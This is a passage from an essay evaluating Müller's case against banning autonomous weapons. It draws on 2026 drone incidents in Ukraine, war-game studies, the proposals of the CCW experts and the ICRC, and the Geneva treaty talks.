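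A Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is closer to what Müller had in mind. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and that it chose its own target in the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

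*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) slightly overstates the drone's autonomy in its headline, because people chose the petrol station as the target. The case supports both sides of the argument about machines. The drone flew badly, as a sceptic would expect. But somebody had trained its software to look for propane tanks, so it was not mistaking them for military vehicles. Müller's phrase "unless programmed to do so" covers this, and a robot's lack of anger does not protect anyone from people who choose to attack a petrol station.

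Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance. More such attacks may follow. Kryzhanivska also reports that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, but autonomous guidance alone does not mean that the drones over Kyiv selected their own targets.

The clearest benefit so far is to soldiers, and it doesn't require machines to choose whom to kill. Ukraine's ground drones completed over 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The total includes deliveries and evacuations, in which a robot can take a soldier's place on a dangerous road.

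None of this evidence compares r2 with r1. A fair comparison would need the number of civilians killed by each kind of force on similar missions, against similar targets, with similar numbers of civilians nearby. Otherwise, an army that sent its autonomous weapons only to empty areas would make them look safer than they are. Even for remote-controlled drones, the question was contentious when Simpson and Müller wrote, and they cite scholars on both sides. The Minab strike cannot settle the question for autonomous weapons either, because Maven is only a decision-support system.

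### Would states fight more often?

The evidence about the frequency of war also comes mostly from remote-controlled drones. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. He studied what happens when someone shoots one down.

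Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people on board had died.

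All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes. The teams that lost a drone proposed none, preferring diplomatic protests, sanctions or a show of force. They also joked about the loss ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), whereas an army colonel on a team that lost a crew said "the gloves are off".

Seven games are very few, and the two versions differed in the number of dead as well as the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American officers and varied what happened to the pilot. They favoured a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived. Similarly, Russia took no observable action after Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed jet the following month.

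Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones may make military action more common but less likely to escalate. In terms of the formula, the probability of conflict goes up and the harm of each conflict goes down. Alnajar's review of the book mentions a less reassuring result, that officers were five times more likely to shoot down an uncrewed Iranian-designed drone than an equally threatening crewed jet. Alnajar also objects that Lin-Greenberg never combines the changes in probability and harm into a verdict on overall violence. Müller's argument has the same gap, though Lin-Greenberg at least has data on some of the effects.

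Losing an autonomous weapon should prompt the same restraint as losing a drone, since neither loss kills a pilot. But autonomous weapons could also start fights that nobody intended. In a RAND war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. This was a single exploratory game, and the specific effects of autonomy on escalation are still "under-explored", according to a paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication.

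Autonomy may also change who takes the blame. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which Americans blamed a drone's operator less for mistakenly killing civilians when the drone had more autonomy. If voters are equally forgiving of politicians, governments will lose less support when an autonomous strike goes wrong.

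Forecasts differ on whether military AI in general will make war more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates it "somewhat likely" that AI in proxy wars will make war between great powers more probable, for instance if an autonomous weapon attacks a great power's forces by mistake. It leaves some counterarguments unresolved, such as that AI might help governments manage crises. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* describes a 2025 RAND study that found AI unlikely to lead to big new wars and suggested its net effect might be stabilising.

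### When the other side catches up

Müller accepts that autonomous weapons would make war more likely in the short run, but sees no reason to expect that in the long run. Every weapon that works at a distance protects whoever has it first. Goliath probably thought David's sling was unfair, he writes, and in 1139 the Lateran Council banned archery and large crossbows against fellow Christians. Once the other side also has the new weapon, "the risk of war goes down again".

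This is plausible when a government wants to attack because it expects an easy victory. It is less plausible for the other reasons on Müller's list. If both sides fight mainly with machines, both may expect to lose few soldiers, and the political hurdle could stay low for both. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, reducing the economic costs of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting. An enemy that catches up can take away the better prospects, but war may still be cheaper than before. However, the dissertation also finds that robots had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention, which is some evidence against Müller's point about the political hurdle.

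A state that is behind can catch up. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) examines Russia's effort to develop its own technology, and Ukraine is doing the same. The fighting has continued even though both sides have drones, but this is little evidence of whether two equally equipped states would start a war.

Many likely opponents will not catch up, however, and Müller himself expects autonomous weapons to prolong low-level wars between unequal sides. He also says the short-run danger depends mainly on who gets the weapons first, and names the United States, China and Russia. Since he wrote, Russia has launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the United States has gone to war with Iran. These wars make the short run look more worrying, even if autonomous weapons did not cause them.

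### Cheap killer robots

Although Müller thinks killer robots are probably good news, he writes that if they become "cheap and easy to obtain or make", the consequences "would certainly be bad", as they are when any weapon becomes more widely available. He thinks we would do well to prevent this.

The hardware is already cheap. According to Ruberry, the Zaporizhzhia drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer. The Insider reports that Ukrainian experts found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer for robots that costs several hundred dollars, in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Nvidia denies selling the part in Russia but admits that resellers offer it widely and that the company cannot trace each one. Ukrainian intelligence found another in a new Russian cruise missile. Its markings showed a manufacturing date of March 2025, well after Western governments had restricted such exports.

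The aircraft are cheap too. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine allocated about €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026, or roughly €3,300 each. The Predator, which dominated the debate when Müller was writing, cost just over $4 million, about a thousand times as much. These figures don't show that militias or criminals have autonomous weapons, because the buyer is a state and most of its drones do not choose their own targets. But the main expense in making a cheap drone autonomous is writing the software, and anyone who obtains a copy can install it on another drone for almost nothing.

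The exception also conflicts with Müller's argument that the danger of war is temporary. That danger passes only if the weapons spread to every state that might otherwise be a tempting target, including poor ones. If all of those states can afford the weapons, militias may be able to afford them too, and Müller's exception would then apply.

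## Whether to ban autonomous weapons or regulate them

Müller wants to keep killer robots from becoming cheap and widespread, but he opposes a ban for three reasons: the law already forbids any weapon that cannot comply with distinction and proportionality, autonomy is too vague to define easily in a treaty, and the weapons could save lives that would be lost under a ban.

The legal point is true, but it doesn't show a ban would be useless. The laws of war already forbade indiscriminate attacks when states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ban still helped, because it is easier to check whether an army has mines than whether it has used each one lawfully. Müller himself wants new law.

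A ban would need a clear definition of autonomy, but so would regulation, since a licensing agency has to know which weapons need a licence. Diplomats have made some progress on a definition. The CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. This definition is close to Müller's and covers the Phalanx.

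The group adopted a revised definition by consensus on 4 September 2026. Earlier that day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers built it for. A weapon can fall outside the definition if the attackers have picked out a particular enemy formation. It is autonomous if they have specified only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to hit.

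Defining autonomous weapons is possible, but checking who complies with the definition will be hard. A software update could make an ordinary drone autonomous, and an inspector could not see the change from the outside.

### Could a ban work?

Müller thinks a ban could be enforced. After mentioning the bans on landmines and chemical weapons, he writes that "we can stop developing these weapons", and the question for him is whether we should. Simpson and Müller also use the landmine treaty against the argument that a state has to build killer robots because others will build them anyway. They think it best to settle the question early, since people find it easier to forgo a future advantage than to give up one they already have.

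The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Müller cites on the problem of definition, argue in their 2013 essay *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a ban would fail. They expected automation to arrive in small steps, with no obvious point at which to stop, and doubted that a ban would restrain the states most likely to build the weapons.

Recent events give them some support. ThePrint mentioned in March 2026 that European countries had withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left. The United States, China and Russia, which Müller expected to get autonomous weapons first, never joined. A country that fears invasion may well treat a ban on autonomous weapons the same way, especially if its enemy has them.

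But most members of the landmine treaty have stayed in it, and a ban can reduce harm without being universal. All three of those powers did join the chemical weapons treaty, so it is a better precedent for Müller's view that a ban is possible. The precedent is still not very close, because armies have found drones far more useful than gas.

Müller's third reason also rests on that usefulness. In the Blavatnik School of Government memo, he and Simpson write that failing to develop autonomous weapons is negligent, other things being equal, just as it is negligent to send infantry into battle without helmets and body armour. But other things are often not equal, because autonomous weapons, unlike body armour, can endanger other people. The argument also has to be made separately for each kind of weapon, since a ban on drones that hunt people would not stop missile-defence guns from saving lives.

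### The licensing scheme

Müller's alternative has a legal and a technical part, each with an international and a national level:

| | International | National |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | International humanitarian law | Criminal law |
| Technical | Performance standards | Enforcement of those standards, plus any special national ones |

The memo fills this in with five recommendations:

1. Set up an international agency to decide how reliably the weapons must comply with distinction and proportionality.
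2. Set up national bodies to adopt those standards, license weapons and control manufacturers.
3. Extend the law of war crimes to people who distribute or use substandard weapons, or who use any autonomous weapon maliciously or with culpable negligence.
4. Allow distribution only if the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than humans pursuing the same targets would.
5. Allow the weapons to kill only when there is a compelling military reason, such as fighting too fast for people to control.

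Müller and Simpson compare the agency to the International Civil Aviation Organization. They expect the national bodies to be less burdensome than they sound, because governments would need similar ones for self-driving cars and delivery drones anyway. National courts would try most offenders, and the International Criminal Court would step in where a state was unable or unwilling to act.

This is much stricter than "regulate, don't ban" suggests. A weapon as dangerous to civilians as human soldiers would not get a licence, and a licensed weapon still could not be used to kill where remote control would be enough. Until a weapon meets both conditions, the scheme amounts to a ban on it. Neither condition appears among the recommendations at the end of Müller's chapter, so someone who reads only the chapter will think him more permissive than he is.

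Müller and Simpson acknowledge the scheme's main weakness, which is that no state has a selfish reason to make sure its own weapons are safe, even though everyone benefits if all states use only safe ones. A government at war can protect its own soldiers by shifting risk onto foreign civilians, and it may still destroy its targets even if it kills many bystanders. Müller and Simpson hope that war crimes law will give states a selfish reason, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel do not belong to the International Criminal Court.

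An outside agency would also need to see how the weapons work and how they perform in tests. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the experts' report in September 2026 on the understanding that the report would not require states to share source code or training data. If states insist on that condition, an international agency could publish standards but would have trouble checking whether anyone met them. The memo gave 2020 as a realistic date for having the basic structures in place, but the agency still does not exist.

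### Is it wrong to let a machine kill someone?

Müller quotes Heyns's summary of the view that robots should not have "the power to decide who should live and die", but never answers it. This objection does not depend on how accurate the weapons are or whether anyone can be blamed for what they do. Heyns argued that a human being should make the decision to use lethal force and so feel the weight of each death. In *Shaking the Foundations*, Human Rights Watch based the objection on dignity, arguing that a machine cannot understand what a life is worth or what it means to lose one, so letting it decide to kill fails to respect the victim.

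Sparrow developed the idea in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He grants that the case for autonomous weapons is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings. But he draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that people must treat an enemy as a person even when they use violence against him. Sparrow thinks a soldier who decides to shoot someone still has a human relationship with the target, and that this relationship may be missing when a robot chooses the target.

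Simpson and Müller had already answered a brief version of this argument, which Sparrow made in a 2007 article, along with the simpler objection that being hunted by a robot is uniquely horrible. They take the horror seriously, allowing that some people might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human to a lower risk of being killed by a machine. They compare this to shoppers who would rather pay a higher price without tax than a lower one that includes it. If enough people felt this way, it might be in everyone's interest to give up the weapons.

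Simpson and Müller expect people to stop feeling that killing by robot is disrespectful. Shoppers disliked self-checkout machines at first and then got used to them. Armies now use artillery to kill people they cannot see, and only someone nostalgic for medieval chivalry would call that disrespectful. Nagel himself said that convention makes a punch in the mouth an insult and not merely an injury. Simpson and Müller think conventions about robots will change too, though they admit that nobody can know this, since most people may never see a killer robot.

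This answers people's horror at killer robots better than it answers the objection from dignity. People have got used to many things that were wrong, so a prediction that they will stop objecting to killer robots does not show that they should. The comparison with a punch helps only if the act is disrespectful because of what it conventionally means. Human Rights Watch objects that the machine does not understand what it is doing, which would still be true if the conventions changed.

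The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in 2016 that Sparrow's distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, because weapons such as cruise missiles don't convey respect for their victims either. They added that sending robots instead of soldiers would be consistent with respecting people if an army could expect to kill fewer civilians that way. In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?*, Sparrow defended the idea that some means of war are wrong in themselves. If he is right, saving civilians does not by itself make such a means acceptable, just as it would not justify torturing a prisoner.

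Jenkins and Purves seem right that it is hard to condemn autonomous weapons without also condemning cruise missiles. Their comparison works less well for a drone that searches a town for people who fit a profile, since whoever launches a cruise missile has at least chosen what to hit. Sparrow's objection does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, because the gun does not target people. So even if Sparrow is right, his objection is a reason to ban only some autonomous weapons.

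### Müller's later view

Müller returned to the subject in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, his 2020 entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He still thought that digital records might help identify those responsible, that the weapons might make wars less bad, and that the difficulty of recognising combatants is a reason not to build weapons that would break the law. He pointed out that military ships are easy to tell from civilian ones.

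He also briefly discussed dignity this time. He cited Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes the weapons, as evidence that even supporters of a ban do not think the argument from dignity is good. This overstates her view. Sharkey advised campaigners not to rely exclusively on dignity, which is compatible with thinking that it matters.

Müller is more pessimistic in the entry than in the chapter in one respect. He wrote in the entry that the main threat is arguably the use of autonomous weapons in asymmetric conflicts or by non-state groups, including criminals, rather than in conventional war. In 2016 he had treated cheap killer robots as an exception to his claim that autonomous killer robots are probably good news.

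### Prohibit some, restrict the rest

Campaigners have also changed their position. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) was urging states to adopt the experts' draft or something stronger. The draft takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons outright and restricting the rest.

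The December 2025 draft would prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and should be able to deactivate the weapon in time. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its mission by itself. Most of the prohibitions repeat existing law, so the restrictions matter more.

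The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes two firmer rules in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would ban all anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those that people trigger by their presence or that have people as their target profile. The second would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A civilian bus, by contrast, can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon strikes.

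Three weapons show how far these proposals differ from Müller and Simpson's.

| Weapon | Blavatnik School of Government memo | GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Allowed with a licence, because people are too slow | Allowed under human control | Allowed under human control |
| Drone that hunts tanks in a bounded area | Allowed if it is safer for civilians than human forces and there is a compelling reason, such as jamming | Allowed if its effects can be anticipated and limited | Allowed on similar terms |
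| Drone that hunts people | Allowed on the same conditions as the tank-hunter | No explicit ban, but states should restrict weapons to "military objects" | Banned |

All three proposals allow the gun and the tank-hunter, but the memo is in some ways the strictest about the tank-hunter. It requires an army to show that the tank-hunter is safer than soldiers and that a remote-controlled drone could not have been used instead, while the Red Cross requires neither. That should surprise anyone who thinks of Müller as the permissive side of this debate.

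Some targets are harder to classify as "military by nature". Simpson and Müller suggested that killer robots could patrol areas held by Islamic State and attack pickup trucks that had heavy machine guns mounted on the back. A pickup is an ordinary civilian vehicle, and lawyers could argue about whether adding a gun makes it military by nature or only by use. The Red Cross's rule would let a Phalanx engage a warship automatically, but probably not a fishing boat packed with explosives.

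The main disagreement is about whether weapons that target people should become legal if they ever pass Müller's test. He thought that recognising individual combatants would be very difficult for some time, so a drone that targets people would probably fail today. The Red Cross gives three reasons against making such weapons legal. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces might start to use them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals or terrorists might also acquire them.

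A good enough machine could resolve the first of these, but better accuracy would make the weapon more attractive to terrorists. Müller agrees that the spread of cheap killer robots would be bad, so he has a reason to accept this ban that doesn't depend on dignity. Accepting it would mean giving up the possibility that robots will someday behave better than frightened soldiers at a checkpoint. That could be a loss, but nobody has yet shown that such a robot can be built.

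### The Geneva talks in 2026

The experts' final report was weaker than the Red Cross had hoped. By July the draft no longer limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, and it contained no ban on targeting people. The draft lost more provisions in the last week. The following week, delegates discussed the result at a meeting to prepare for November's review conference. The United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations forced fundamental changes at the last minute. France lists several missing elements, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

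Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce harm, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. Müller could have made the first two points, but he would not accept Russia's conclusion, because he wants binding international standards.

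The United States praised the new definition and asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with subgroups on technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Austria had argued earlier in the meeting that more discussion would not settle anything and that states should start negotiating. Switzerland also wanted negotiations toward a legally binding agreement, though it was open to combining binding and non-binding parts.

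In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members, a narrow majority. In October, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But any one member of the CCW can block a decision there.

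The review conference ended on 21 November. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not decide whether it would be binding.

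Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. States used such a process to ban anti-personnel mines. When the CCW failed to agree on a ban in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate one elsewhere, and they signed it 14 months later without the United States, Russia or China.
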